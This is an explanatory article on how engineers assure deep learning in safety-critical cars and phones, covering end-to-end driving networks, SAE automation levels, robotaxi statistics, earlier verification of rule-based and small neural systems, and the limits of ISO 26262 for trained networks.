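# Assuring deep learning in safety-critical products such as cars and smartphones

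## Deep learning in cars and phones, and what it means to assure it

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which software learns its behaviour from examples, using an artificial neural network with many layers. A deep learning system is a product or component whose behaviour comes mainly from such a network. Deep learning became the standard technique for recognising images in the years after 2012. Manufacturers have since built it into products whose failure can hurt people, such as cars that steer and brake, driverless taxis, and phones that unlock by face, call for help after a crash or warn of an irregular heartbeat. Assurance is the work of giving confidence, justified by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe in its stated use. Engineers have done this work for brakes, airbags and engine controllers for decades, but most of their methods rely on a written description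 of what the device should do in each situation, which nobody has produced for a neural network.

### How a network learns to steer

A neural network is a long calculation. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image. These pass through layers of multiplication and addition, with a simple nonlinear step between layers, to produce an answer such as a steering angle. The multipliers are the network's weights, or parameters. Training is the search for weights that give good answers.

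Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, described a steering network small enough to follow through the whole process. The team, at the chipmaker Nvidia, mounted three cameras behind a car's windscreen, drove around (mostly in central New Jersey) and recorded each image together with the driver's steering at that moment. By late March 2016 they had about 72 hours of driving. In training, an image goes into the network, which computes a proposed steering command. The training program compares that command with what the driver did, and a procedure called backpropagation works out which way to nudge each of the 250,000 weights so that the gap shrinks. Then comes the next image. Over n images, the quantity that training tries to make small is the mean squared error:

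(1/n) × Σ (proposed steering − driver's steering)²

Much of the engineering went into the training examples. Ordinary driving is mostly on straight road, so the Nvidia team raised the share of curves. Competent drivers also seldom drift off course, so recordings of them contain almost nothing about how to recover. Where earlier engineers would have written a recovery rule, the team generated shifted and rotated versions of the images and paired each with the steering that would return the car to its proper position in two seconds.

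Bojarski and colleagues mainly wanted to avoid choosing features such as lane markings and guard rails by hand and then writing "if, then, else" rules based on them. Roads vary too much for anyone to write a complete set of such rules. The trained network responded to the outline of the road although nobody had labelled outlines for it. NVIDIA later reported that the network also used cues such as bushes along the road's edge, which engineers would have struggled to anticipate.

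The drawback is that nobody can tell how the network works by reading it. It is stored as 250,000 numbers, and even its developers could not cleanly separate the part that interprets the image from the part that controls the steering. On a typical drive the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. That was remarkable for 72 hours of training data, but a human still had to steer for roughly one minute in fifty. Bojarski and colleagues concluded that more work was needed, including on methods to verify the network's robustness.

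### From image contests to driverless taxis

The idea was old by then. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, a tiny network by later standards, steered a vehicle on public roads. A radio-controlled predecessor of Nvidia's system, built in the early 2000s, crashed about every 20 metres in complex surroundings. The supply of labelled images, and of graphics processors fast enough to train on them, later grew. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) described a network with 60 million parameters, trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. For 17% of the test images, the network's five best guesses did not include the right category. This was a large improvement on earlier methods, and it counted as excellent in a field where a wrong answer did no harm.

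Carmakers brought image recognition into ordinary cars through driver assistance, in which a forward camera finds lane lines and other vehicles and the car steers or brakes accordingly. The usual design was a chain of separate modules, in which one perceived the surroundings, another predicted what other road users would do, a third planned a path and a fourth controlled the wheels. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each module has a clear job and failures that are fairly easy to understand, but that the perception module may improve on its own score without improving the driving.

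In response, end-to-end driving uses one network, or a jointly trained chain of networks, to turn sensor data into a driving path or controls. Nvidia's network did this without separate stages. Later systems such as UniAD keep recognisable stages for detection, mapping and prediction but train them together to improve the final plan, and some recent ones add language models. Joint training makes it harder to write a requirement for any one stage.

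Phones also use deep learning. Apple announced face unlock with the iPhone X in September 2017, and MacRumors' *Apple Shares In-Depth Security Info on Face ID in New White Paper* (2017) covered the company's white paper that month. The phone projects thousands of infrared dots to form a depth map of the face. A neural network turns the scan into what Apple calls a mathematical representation, which the phone compares with the one its owner enrolled. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, the company developed these networks with over a billion images and trained another network to resist attempts to unlock the phone with photographs or masks.

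Driver assistance is now common in new cars in China, the world's largest car market. The share of new passenger cars there with combined steering and speed assistance rose from 16.2% in 2020 to 64.9% in 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Smart Driving Installation Rate Exceeds 70%, Trust Test Has Just Begun* (2026). By July 2026 the share was 70.5%, and 34.2% of new cars could also follow a navigation route under the driver's supervision, according to Xinhua's *China cultivates robust ecosystem for intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). Owners also use these systems. Huawei, which supplies them to several carmakers, reports 15.785 billion km of assisted driving, though its customers may well be keener to use them than most drivers.

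Driverless taxis are fewer and growing faster. Waymo (2023), the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, published results from its first million miles without a human driver in February 2023. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) put the total at 127 million miles through September 2025. Waymo now reports 271.3 million miles (about 437 million km) through June 2026 and, by its own comparison, 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By September 2026 the service covered 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. California alone accounted for 1,528,823 rides that month, or about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard (2026)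 in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Nearly half of the miles Waymo drove in the state that quarter carried no passenger, which is a problem for the business but does not change the risk to pedestrians.

### Who is driving, and who catches the error

The industry sorts these systems into the six levels defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels describe how the work of driving is divided between person and machine.

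- At Level 0 the person does all the driving. Automatic emergency braking belongs here, because it steps in only for a moment.
- At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed on a sustained basis.
- At Level 2 it handles both, while the driver watches the road, supervises and remains responsible.
- At Level 3 the system does all the driving in certain conditions and nobody need supervise it, but a person must be ready to take over when it issues a request.
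- At Level 4 it needs no such person. If something fails, the system itself brings the car to a stable stop.
- Level 5 is Level 4 without restrictions on where and when.

SAE International groups Levels 1 and 2 as driver support and Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving. Its standard calls Level 1 "driver assistance" and Level 2 "partial driving automation". But in the Chinese figures above, "driver assistance" includes Level 2 systems, as it usually does in discussions of cars on sale.

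Level 3 is still rare in China. The manufacturer BAIC has run 30 Arcfox cars on designated Beijing expressways since January 2026, and by mid-October they had driven just over 150,000 km, according to Xinhua.

The "certain conditions" are the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which an automated system is designed to work. One of SAE International's examples is a feature that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. A narrow domain makes the task easier and reduces the number of situations in which the maker has to show that the system is safe. SAE International expects Level 3 and Level 4 features to monitor their own limits and to operate only within them. It does not expect this of Level 2 features, so the driver may have to notice that the lane markings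 have run out.

The manufacturer decides a feature's level, which describes the roles the driver and the system are meant to play, whatever they do in practice. A Level 2 system that steers is still Level 2 when the driver reads messages instead of supervising it. A higher level also does not mean that a system is better. For example, an airport shuttle on a fenced track can be Level 4.

The table takes six functions and asks of each what stands between a wrong answer from the network and somebody getting hurt.

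| Function | What the network decides | Harm if it errs | What catches the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic emergency braking | Whether a vehicle or person is in the car's path | A collision at full speed, or hard braking for nothing in front of other traffic | The driver, who is driving throughout |
| Driver assistance (Level 2) | Where the lane runs, what is in it, which path and speed to take | The car leaves its lane or brakes too late | The supervising driver, if attentive |
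| Driverless taxi (Level 4) | The same, for the whole trip | A collision, with nobody at the wheel to prevent it | The system's own checks and its ability to stop safely |
| Face unlock | Whether the face is live and belongs to the owner | A stranger gets into the phone, or the owner cannot | The network that looks for photos and masks; the passcode, for a rejected owner |
| Crash detection | Whether a jolt was a car crash | No call for help, or a false call to the emergency services | The user, who can cancel a false call |
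| Heart-rhythm alert | Whether a pulse pattern looks irregular | An illness goes untreated, or a healthy person worries | A doctor, for a false alarm |

For the phone functions, the last column mostly covers false alarms, which get noticed because somebody has to deal with them. Missed detections are harder to catch. If a phone fails to recognise a crash, the injured driver may be unable to correct the mistake, and a person who never receives a heart alert has no reason to see a doctor. Similarly, a phone's owner notices at once when face unlock rejects them, but may never learn that it accepted a stranger. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* explains that Face ID also authorises payments, so a false match could expose more than the owner's photographs.

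Driverless taxis can get help from people remotely. According to Hubbard's figures, Waymo's remote staff helped its cars about four times per 100 rides in California in the third quarter of 2026. SAE International defines remote assistance as giving information or advice to a car that cannot work out how to proceed, which does not include driving the car remotely. Such assistance is of little use against an error that the car has not noticed.

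### Hazards, verification and validation

A hazard is a condition of the product that can lead to harm, such as braking too late for a pedestrian. Most of a network's mistakes are not hazards. Nvidia's system processed 30 images a second, so if it misread one image, the next arrived a thirtieth of a second later, when the car would hardly have moved off its line. The same misreading could be a hazard if it lasted two seconds on a bend. The number of wrong answers is therefore little guide to safety until someone has worked out which of them can hurt a person, in which circumstances, and how long they have to last.

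Verification is checking that a system meets its written requirements. Validation is checking that a system which meets those requirements is safe and fit for use. Suppose a car is required to detect 99.9% of pedestrians at 50 metres in daylight. Engineers verify this by running the network on a large set of labelled images and counting how many pedestrians it detects. A car that passes may still be unsafe. Most of the pedestrians it misses may be people in wheelchairs, because the training images contained few of them, or the dangerous cases may usually involve someone stepping out from behind a van at 10 metres. Gasgoo reports a similar complaint from Xiao Lingyun, an official at China's vehicle recall centre, who finds that current tests largely follow standards, while real roads present non-standard conditions every day.

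*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) explains why deep learning makes both activities harder. Assurance normally starts from stated requirements and assumptions, then shows that the system works correctly as long as the assumptions hold. A conventional controller's assumptions are written down, but many of a trained network's are implicit in its training data. If Nvidia's 72 hours happened to include no flooded road, then the network carries an assumption that roads won't be flooded, which nobody chose or recorded. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data used to train and test a network and the data it meets in use. Further training also changes the weights, so evidence about the old version need not hold for the new one. Ullrich and colleagues judged in 2024 that adequate assurance for such systems did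 not yet exist, and that formal proofs of safety were not to be expected for networks this complex.

### One error in ten million kilometres

How good would a network have to be? Take a driver-assistance system that makes one dangerous error every 10 million km, an invented figure. A person who drives 30 km a day covers about 11,000 km a year and would wait some 900 years for the error to turn up. To that driver the system looks perfect. Now put it in a million cars:

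1,000,000 cars × 30 km a day = 30,000,000 km a day

30,000,000 km ÷ 10,000,000 km per error = 3 errors a day

That is about 1,100 a year. If supervising drivers catch 99 of every 100, they still miss one about every 33 days. At the same assumed rate, the assisted distance Huawei reports would contain almost 1,600 dangerous errors. Neither an owner's good experience nor a long, uneventful test drive is enough to distinguish a system like this from one ten times worse.

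Three errors a day is also an average, and the errors may not be spread evenly. Human drivers make different mistakes from one another, but a million cars with the same weights all compute the same answer from the same image. If the flaw appears only when fresh snow covers the lane lines, and the region has 20 such days a year, the fleet will go for months without an incident and then have about 55 dangerous errors on each snowy day, all of the same kind.

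Waymo's difficulties with roadworks suggest that a weakness shared across a fleet can disrupt an operator's service everywhere it runs. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after they had entered work zones (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Although the ban applied only in California, Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every market.

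## How rule-based systems and small neural networks were checked

Engineers had to check software that had no complete specification well before deep learning. In the 1980s they faced this problem with expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to a case. Most stored that knowledge as if-then rules, and a separate program, the inference engine, worked out which rules applied and drew their conclusions. One rule's conclusion could satisfy another rule's condition, so an answer might depend on a long chain of rules.

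Early developers mostly ran example cases and looked at the answers, according to Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*. But even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee that a rule base is free of errors, as Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe argued in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*. In 1982 they described a program that examined the rules themselves in ONCOCIN, their expert system that advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on treatment, including drug doses. For each decision, the program tabulated every combination of conditions and worked out which rules covered it. The table for one drug's dose had three conditions with two values each, giving eight combinations. In it the program found two rules that gave different doses in the same situation, two that duplicated each other, and two combinations that no rule covered.

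### CHECK on seven rules

The aerospace company Lockheed built a more general tool called CHECK. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) reports its use on a wide variety of rule bases. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) describes how CHECK works in enough detail to follow by hand. Suppose an engineer has written these seven rules for a simple braking adviser, and has declared that the gap to the car ahead can be short, medium or long and that the road can be wet or dry.

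| Rule | If | Then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The gap is short and the road is wet | Brake |
| 2 | The road is wet and the gap is short | Brake |
| 3 | The gap is short | Brake |
| 4 | The gap is short and the road is wet | Do not brake |
| 5 | The car is to brake | Turn on the warning light |
| 6 | The warning light is on | Brake |
| 7 | The gap is long | Do not brake |

CHECK compares every rule with every other. For n rules that is n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 21 pairs here. It records how their conditions compare in one table and how their conclusions compare in another. A further table marks each place where one rule's conclusion appears among another rule's conditions. From these tables and the engineer's declarations, CHECK can report five problems:

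- Rules 1 and 4 conflict, because they have the same conditions and opposite conclusions. (Rule 4 also clashes with rules 2 and 3 whenever the road is wet.)
- Rule 2 is redundant. It is rule 1 with the conditions in a different order.
- Rule 3 subsumes rule 1, meaning that whenever rule 1 applies, rule 3 applies too and gives the same answer.
- Rules 5 and 6 are circular. Braking turns on the warning light, and the light is a reason to brake, so a carelessly written inference engine could go round for ever.
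- A case is missing, because no rule mentions a medium gap.

CHECK would also report that no rule mentions a dry road, which is harmless because rules 3 and 7 apply whatever the road is like. A person therefore has to go through the reports and decide which ones matter. Suwa and colleagues treated only conflicts as certain evidence of an error. A redundant rule may do no damage until somebody edits one copy and forgets the other, and an expert may have written a narrower rule on purpose. Suwa and colleagues' own program could propose missing rules for combinations that make no sense, such as pregnant men.

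Another serious weakness of CHECK was that it compared rules only in pairs, so it missed conflicts that arose through chains of rules. For example, if a short gap implies danger, danger implies braking, and a third rule forbids braking at a short gap, the rules conflict even though no two of them contradict each other directly. KB-Reducer, which AT&T developed in 1987, could find such conflicts by tracing each conclusion back to the sets of inputs that produce it.

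Suppose the engineer repairs everything, but the rules call for braking when the gap is long and not when it is short. They still pass, because they contain no conflicts or missing rules. CHECK compares rules only with one another and with what the engineer has declared, so it cannot show that the engineer misunderstood driving.

### What NASA wanted in addition

NASA was considering expert systems for aircraft and for a space station, where some failures would kill people. Johnson, a researcher at NASA's Langley Research Center, wrote in *Validation of Highly Reliable, Real-Time Knowledge-Based Systems* (NASA, 1989) that consistency and completeness checks were necessary but insufficient for life-critical use, because they look only for a limited number of error types specified beforehand. Testing could not be relied on to find the remaining errors, because a realistic rule base was too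 complex to test exhaustively, and running it through the expected scenarios would mostly uncover obvious errors.

The missing specification made this worse. Assessors of conventional software could trace each part of the program back to a requirement, but the developers of an expert system often found out what it should do while they were building it, from experts who might disagree. Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert, in *Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program*, surveyed 70 people, nearly all of them developers and most of them in aerospace. They found that 52% of the systems had no documented requirements and that 62% of respondents thought their system was less accurate than the human expert. Yet 96% of those who gave an opinion believed their system was at least as reliable as typical conventional software. They were mostly judging their own work, and it is hard to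 see what they could have based that confidence on where nobody had written down what the system should do. Kelley and colleagues also reviewed 50 distinct checking requirements for the space station's software and judged that 16 were uniquely difficult or impossible for an expert system to meet.

Johnson proposed separating a system's performance goals from its safety requirements, which set out what it must do and must never do to remain safe. Developers could leave the performance goals vague at first. They would have to state the safety requirements precisely, grade them by the harm a violation could cause (as the car industry's standard ISO 26262 later did in its own way), and prove mathematically that the system met the most critical ones. Johnson also wanted developers to look for places where a slight change in input produced an extreme change in output, as a sign of a likely error.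 The proofs turned out to be difficult. Preece later listed four attempts to adapt proof and verification methods from other software. One, based on IBM's "Cleanroom" method, had succeeded on a system of industrial size, while the others had handled only toy examples.

Better testing helped too. In *Testing Expert Systems*, Chang and Stachowitz described how to generate test cases that together use every rule at least once. Four cases were enough for their example, an eight-rule program for grading a quiz. But using each rule once does not cover the ways rules combine, and the developers Kelley and colleagues interviewed generally tested each rule as if it stood alone. Chang and Stachowitz also noted that a computer can generate an input for which nobody knows the right output. A human expert may then have to judge the answer.

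These checks still had value. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Verification, Validation and Evaluation of Expert Systems, Volume I, A FHWA Handbook* (1995) reports that agency staff worked through a 327-rule system for road maintenance with pen and paper and found programming errors that its developers and users had not known about. They could do this because the rules were written in a form that a person could read.

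### Assessing networks with a few inputs

A trained neural network contains no such statements. Morgan and Austin (1995), in *Safety critical neural networks*, complained that engineers had no trusted techniques for using networks in safety-critical systems and no unambiguous way to specify a network.

Aston University and Lloyd's Register, a company that assesses the safety of ships and industrial equipment, developed practical guidelines for assessing neural networks that classify inputs or estimate a number (Nabney, Paven and colleagues, 1997, *Practical assessment of neural network applications*). Paven (1996) had limited the work to the two main types of network then in use, reasoning that a framework general enough for every type might miss mistakes specific to one of them.

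Under the guidelines, the training data counted as part of the program, so developers had to keep it under the same control as other project documents. They also had to record the random numbers used to start training and to split the data, so that an assessor could repeat the experiment. They had to train several times from different starting points, because one run can settle on a poor set of weights. The network was judged by its performance on data it had not been trained on. In safety-critical use, a further check detected novel inputs, those in regions where the training data had been sparse, and marked the network's answers to them as unreliable.

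Nabney and colleagues tried the guidelines on two real projects. One was Questar, a product that uses recordings of brain activity to track how deeply a person is asleep. It analysed a night's recording in 10 seconds, while an expert needed about an hour, and its developers had compared it with manual analysis on 7,200 samples. The assessors praised the testing but found that the developers had set the performance targets only at the end of the project, which makes targets easier to meet. Questar also tended to classify unfamiliar recordings as "awake" and had no way to detect them. The developers had added error bars, which give a range of likely values around each answer, but these were unreliable on new data.

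The other project was a network for controlling a car engine. Engine controllers of the time looked up ignition timing and the amount of fuel in tables. Engineers divided each input, such as speed or load, into 16 bands, filled in some cells by experiment and interpolated between them. Aston was developing a network to replace the interpolation. The assessors found the technical work good, but the developers had not ranked their objectives or tested their assumption about the noise in the measurements.

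Nabney and colleagues considered formal proof of correctness generally impractical, as it is for ordinary software, but concluded that assessors should be able to verify and validate a carefully developed network about as effectively as conventional software. Two projects, one of them Aston's own prototype, are limited evidence for that conclusion. Nabney and colleagues' criticisms are better supported, since even these skilled teams put no numerical targets in their specifications.

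### Networks that give advice, and networks built from rules

In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's safety regulator, published a review of neural networks in safety-related industry. Kurd and Kelly (2003), in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, cited it for the range of uses and reported that networks had been kept to advisory roles because nobody had argued convincingly that they were safe. In an advisory role a person makes the final decision, which is a protection if that person has time to think and another source of information. Johnson had already pointed out that in many emergencies a pilot has no time to consider how an advisory system reached its conclusion and must quickly do what it recommends.

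Kurd and Kelly asked what a network would have to satisfy to go beyond advice. Their answer was four criteria:

- The network computes the intended function, or a part of it for which engineers have identified and dealt with all the hazards.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, and further learning does not spoil answers that were previously right.
- It copes safely with faulty inputs, meaning inputs outside the specified set. Kurd and Kelly made this one optional, depending on the application.
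- It does not produce hazardous outputs, whatever the input.

A high score on a test set does not establish any of these. Kurd and Kelly wanted arguments based on analysis of the network's internal workings as well as on tests. They objected that earlier work, including the Aston guidelines, still treated the network as a black box. For hazardous outputs, they thought a monitor or a fixed limit might be enough. If engineers know that a steering command above some angle is dangerous at motorway speed, they can block it without knowing how the network produced it.

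For the intended function, Kurd and Kelly needed a network that people could read, so they built one out of rules. *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) describes a constrained network whose contents engineers can express as fuzzy rules, in which a condition can hold to a degree. For instance, a rule might reduce fuel slightly when the turbine is hot, and a turbine at a certain temperature might count as 70% hot. Training adjusts the rules within limits set by a hazard analysis. The most direct application to aircraft was *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd and Kelly, 2005), which used such a network for jet engines.

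This largely restores the separate statements that engineers could inspect when they checked expert systems. It also brings back the limitation that led people to use neural networks, because someone has to be able to express the task in a manageable number of rules. Such rules suit inputs like temperature, pressure and fuel flow, but not the pixels of a camera image, because nobody can tell from "pixel 2,417 is fairly bright" whether a child is in the road. Kurd and Kelly expected that constraints strong enough to support a safety argument might somewhat reduce the network's performance.

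### Proving a network right between the test points

When a network has few inputs and engineers already have a function that gives acceptable answers, such as an engine's interpolated look-up table, they can test the network on a grid of inputs and prove a limit on its error everywhere between the grid points. This gives more assurance than sample testing alone.

Write f(x) for the network's output and g(x) for the reference answer, where x stands for all the inputs together. The network has a slope bound L if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than L × d. The reference has a slope bound M in the same sense. Suppose that the largest difference between network and reference at any tested point is E, and that every possible input lies within a distance δ of a tested point. Now take any untested input x, and call the nearest tested point p. The difference at x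 can be no larger than the sum of three steps, from f(x) to f(p), from there to g(p), and from there to g(x):

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(p)| + |f(p) − g(p)| + |g(p) − g(x)|

Since x and p are at most δ apart, the network accounts for at most Lδ and the reference for at most Mδ. The step in the middle is a tested difference, so it is at most E. Therefore:

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ E + (L + M)δ

Suppose a network sets ignition timing from engine speed and load, each scaled from 0 to 1, and engineers test every combination of 100 evenly spaced levels of each. The levels are about 0.01 apart, so every input is within about 0.005 of a tested point (taking distance as the larger of the differences in speed and load). If the largest tested error is 0.2 degrees and both slope bounds are 20 degrees per unit, the error for any combination of speed and load is at most about 0.2 + 40 × 0.005 = 0.4 degrees. This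 proof only limits how far the network can differ from the reference table, so if the table is wrong for some engine condition, the network will reproduce that error to within about 0.4 degrees.

The difficulty is the number of tests. With 100 levels per input, k inputs need 100^k points:

| Inputs | Points to test | Time at a million tests a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10,000 | A hundredth of a second |
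| 6 | 1,000,000,000,000 | About 12 days |
| 8 | 10,000,000,000,000,000 | About 317 years |

Testing six inputs on a grid is still feasible if each test is only a calculation, but not if each test needs a running engine. An image has far too many inputs for either kind of test. A black-and-white picture of 64 by 64 pixels, which is much too coarse for driving, has 4,096 inputs. Even with only two levels per pixel, there are 2^4096 possible pictures, or about 10^1233. Testing all of them would still prove almost nothing about real camera images, because a mid-grey pixel lies halfway between black and white, which makes δ half of the whole range.

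The other terms in the bound, L and M, also cause problems. Engineers can calculate a safe value for L by multiplying together the most that each layer could magnify a difference. If ten layers could each triple a difference, the product is 59,049, which may be far steeper than any slope the network actually has. M has no finite value for a question like "is there a pedestrian?" because the reference answer jumps from no to yes at some point. No one has written down such a reference for every possible image, either. Modern formal verification avoids the grid by reasoning about whole regions of inputs at once, but it still requires someone to specify the right answer for each region.

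### What carries over to deep learning

These methods depended on five conditions. Deep learning for camera images rules out three of them: rules that people can read, a small number of inputs, and a known right answer for every input. The manufacturer can still meet the other two, fixed weights and an advisory role, by stopping the network from learning after release and keeping a person in charge of the decision.

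| Condition | Where engineers relied on it | What happens with deep learning | What they can still use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readable rules | CHECK; Kurd and Kelly's fuzzy rules | The knowledge is spread over the weights | Searching for conflicts and gaps in written requirements and in the labels of training images |
| Few inputs | Tables of combinations; the grid | One image has thousands of inputs or more | Proving a limit on the error in a small region around one image |
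| A known right answer | Expected test results; the grid's reference function | People can label the images they have, but not every possible image | Limits on dangerous outputs, which do not require the right answer |
| Fixed weights | Any proof or test result for one trained network | Still possible, but every update produces a different network | Control over data and versions, and a fresh assessment after each change |
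| An advisory role | Networks in medicine and industry | Survives in Level 2 driving, where a person supervises, and disappears in a driverless taxi | A separate check with the power to overrule the network |

Aston's advice to watch for novel inputs also matters more for a car than it did for an engine table. With two inputs, an engineer can plot the training data and see which inputs it doesn't cover. With thousands of pixels, nearly every image is new in some respect, and it is hard to distinguish harmless novelty, such as an unfamiliar shade of paint, from dangerous novelty. Questar's developers knew that their product tended to classify unfamiliar recordings as wakefulness. A driving network that can only output "car", "cyclist", "pedestrian" or "clear road" has the same weakness, because it has to give one of those labels to a mattress that has fallen onto the motorway.

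## Writing safety requirements for a system that learns from examples

ISO 26262, an international standard first published in 2011 and updated in 2018, describes how carmakers write safety requirements for electronics. Engineers identify a hazard that could arise on the road, grade how much it matters, and derive requirements that a programmer can implement, linking each one to its hazard. For a neural network that recognises pedestrians, engineers can still identify and grade the hazards, but most of the work of turning them into implementable requirements fails.

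### One hazard, from the road to the code

Take a car that brakes too late for a pedestrian. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so the engineers suppose that some part of the car has failed and caused the late braking. They then rate three things, using classes that Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, set out:

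- Severity runs from 1 (light or moderate injuries) to 3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive).
- Exposure runs from 1 to 4 and reflects how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure would matter.
- Controllability runs from 1 (simple to control) to 3 (difficult or impossible), depending on whether the driver or somebody else can still prevent the harm.

The three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check whatever prevents the hazard. The standard gives the result as a table, but the table amounts to adding the ratings up. A sum of 10 is ASIL D, the strictest grade, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Anything lower is "QM", for quality management, which means that the company's ordinary quality process is enough. Here are some plausible ratings for late braking:

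| Car | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless taxi in a city | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
| Level 2 car in a city, with its driver supervising | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | C |
| Driverless car that uses only motorways | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | B |

The grade therefore depends on what the engineers believe about the roads and the driver. If they overestimate how well drivers supervise the car, the Level 2 car gets a lower grade than it should.

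For the taxi, the engineers write a safety goal, such as "the car shall brake in time for a pedestrian in its path". The goal has grade D, and every requirement that they derive from it inherits that grade, although they may split the grade between independent redundant parts. Suppose the taxi may drive at 80 km/h on the city's faster roads. It covers 11 m in the half second it takes to compute and build up brake pressure, and needs another 35 m to stop at a firm deceleration of 7 m/s². The perception software therefore has to report the pedestrian at 46 m or more. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes how BMW developed its first Level 3 system, gives a similar example requirement that the system shall detect a pedestrian within 50 m, with an error of at most 1 m in the distance.

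*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists the evidence that ISO 26262 requires at the software level, including written safety requirements, verification of each unit of code and tests of the units together. Reviewers read the code to check that it meets the requirements. Testers run it and measure code coverage, the share of the program that their tests execute. Statement coverage counts the statements that have run at least once. Branch coverage measures whether each "if" has gone both ways. A stricter measure, for the highest grade, requires tests in which each condition inside a decision changes the outcome by itself.

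Coverage is useful because it reveals cases the tests missed. If a programmer has written "if the road is wet, double the braking distance" and no test includes a wet road, the coverage tool marks that line as never executed.

### Where the method breaks down

The first obstacle is defining "pedestrian", which Salay and Czarnecki (2018) tried to do in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, in a standing posture, is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this definition leaves out a person in a wheelchair. Nearly all pedestrians are less than 8 feet (2.4 m) tall, but that doesn't distinguish them from other objects, such as dustbins. Adding more detail doesn't help much, because a program would then have to recognise a leg or a torso among the pixels, and nobody has a complete definition of those either.

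A training set is no replacement. It gives the right answer for a finite number of images, whereas a specification covers every image that could ever arrive. Salay and Czarnecki therefore wanted engineers to write down whatever they could. A height limit is one such partial requirement. Another is that certain changes to an image must not change the answer. If F is the network and g is an operation that shifts the picture one pixel to the right, then for every image I:

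F(g(I)) = F(I)

Engineers can check a trained network against statements like this, or use them to choose its design. They can also avoid the definition with a requirement such as "Detect obstacles within 10 metres", which a programmer can meet with radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). A car that brakes for every obstacle also brakes for pedestrians. Unfortunately, it also brakes for drifting plastic bags, and braking hard unnecessarily endangers the traffic behind it.

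Suppose the network nevertheless locates the pedestrian to within 1 m in 999 encounters out of 1,000. In an ordinary program, a wrong answer is a bug, and ISO 26262 requires developers to fix it. Werling and colleagues consider this rule the standard's most significant limitation for automated driving. Engineers can retrain the network on the case it missed, but intensive testing will always find another combination of conditions in which it misses someone. The detection requirement would count as violated even if the network failed in only one encounter in a million.

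Reviewing the network is no easier, because no particular weight handles a pedestrian at night the way a line of a program can. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) found that about 40% of the 34 techniques that the standard lists for individual units of software do not apply to a trained model at all, such as a rule against using the same variable name for several purposes. A year later Salay and Czarnecki scored the standard's verification and testing methods, giving double weight to those it highly recommends. If engineers have a specification but cannot interpret the implementation, they can still use 97% of the testing methods by weight but only 26% of the verification methods. If they can interpret the implementation but have no specification, they lose about half of each. Salay and Czarnecki did not score the combination found in a pedestrian detector, which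 has neither a complete specification nor a readable implementation.

Those testing methods include code coverage, which engineers can still measure but which hardly means anything for a network. The program that runs a network is short and repeats the same few operations for each layer. Every image goes through all of it, so one test can execute nearly all the code. Branch coverage fares no better. The nonlinear step between layers often consists of replacing negative numbers with zero, and a single image normally produces plenty of both negative and positive numbers. The result would be much the same if somebody replaced all the weights with random ones. And since no line of the program deals with wet roads, a test set without any wet roads leaves no gap in the coverage report. (Researchers have tried counting active neurons instead of lines.)

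Engineers in the Swedish vehicle industry reached similar conclusions. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) describes six workshops held in a project whose partners included Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo. The workshops used a camera that detects animals as the example. The paper concludes that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of deep networks. Participants left with basic questions about what counts as sufficient coverage for a network, which measure of accuracy belongs in its requirements, and whether a misclassification could be treated as a hardware failure.

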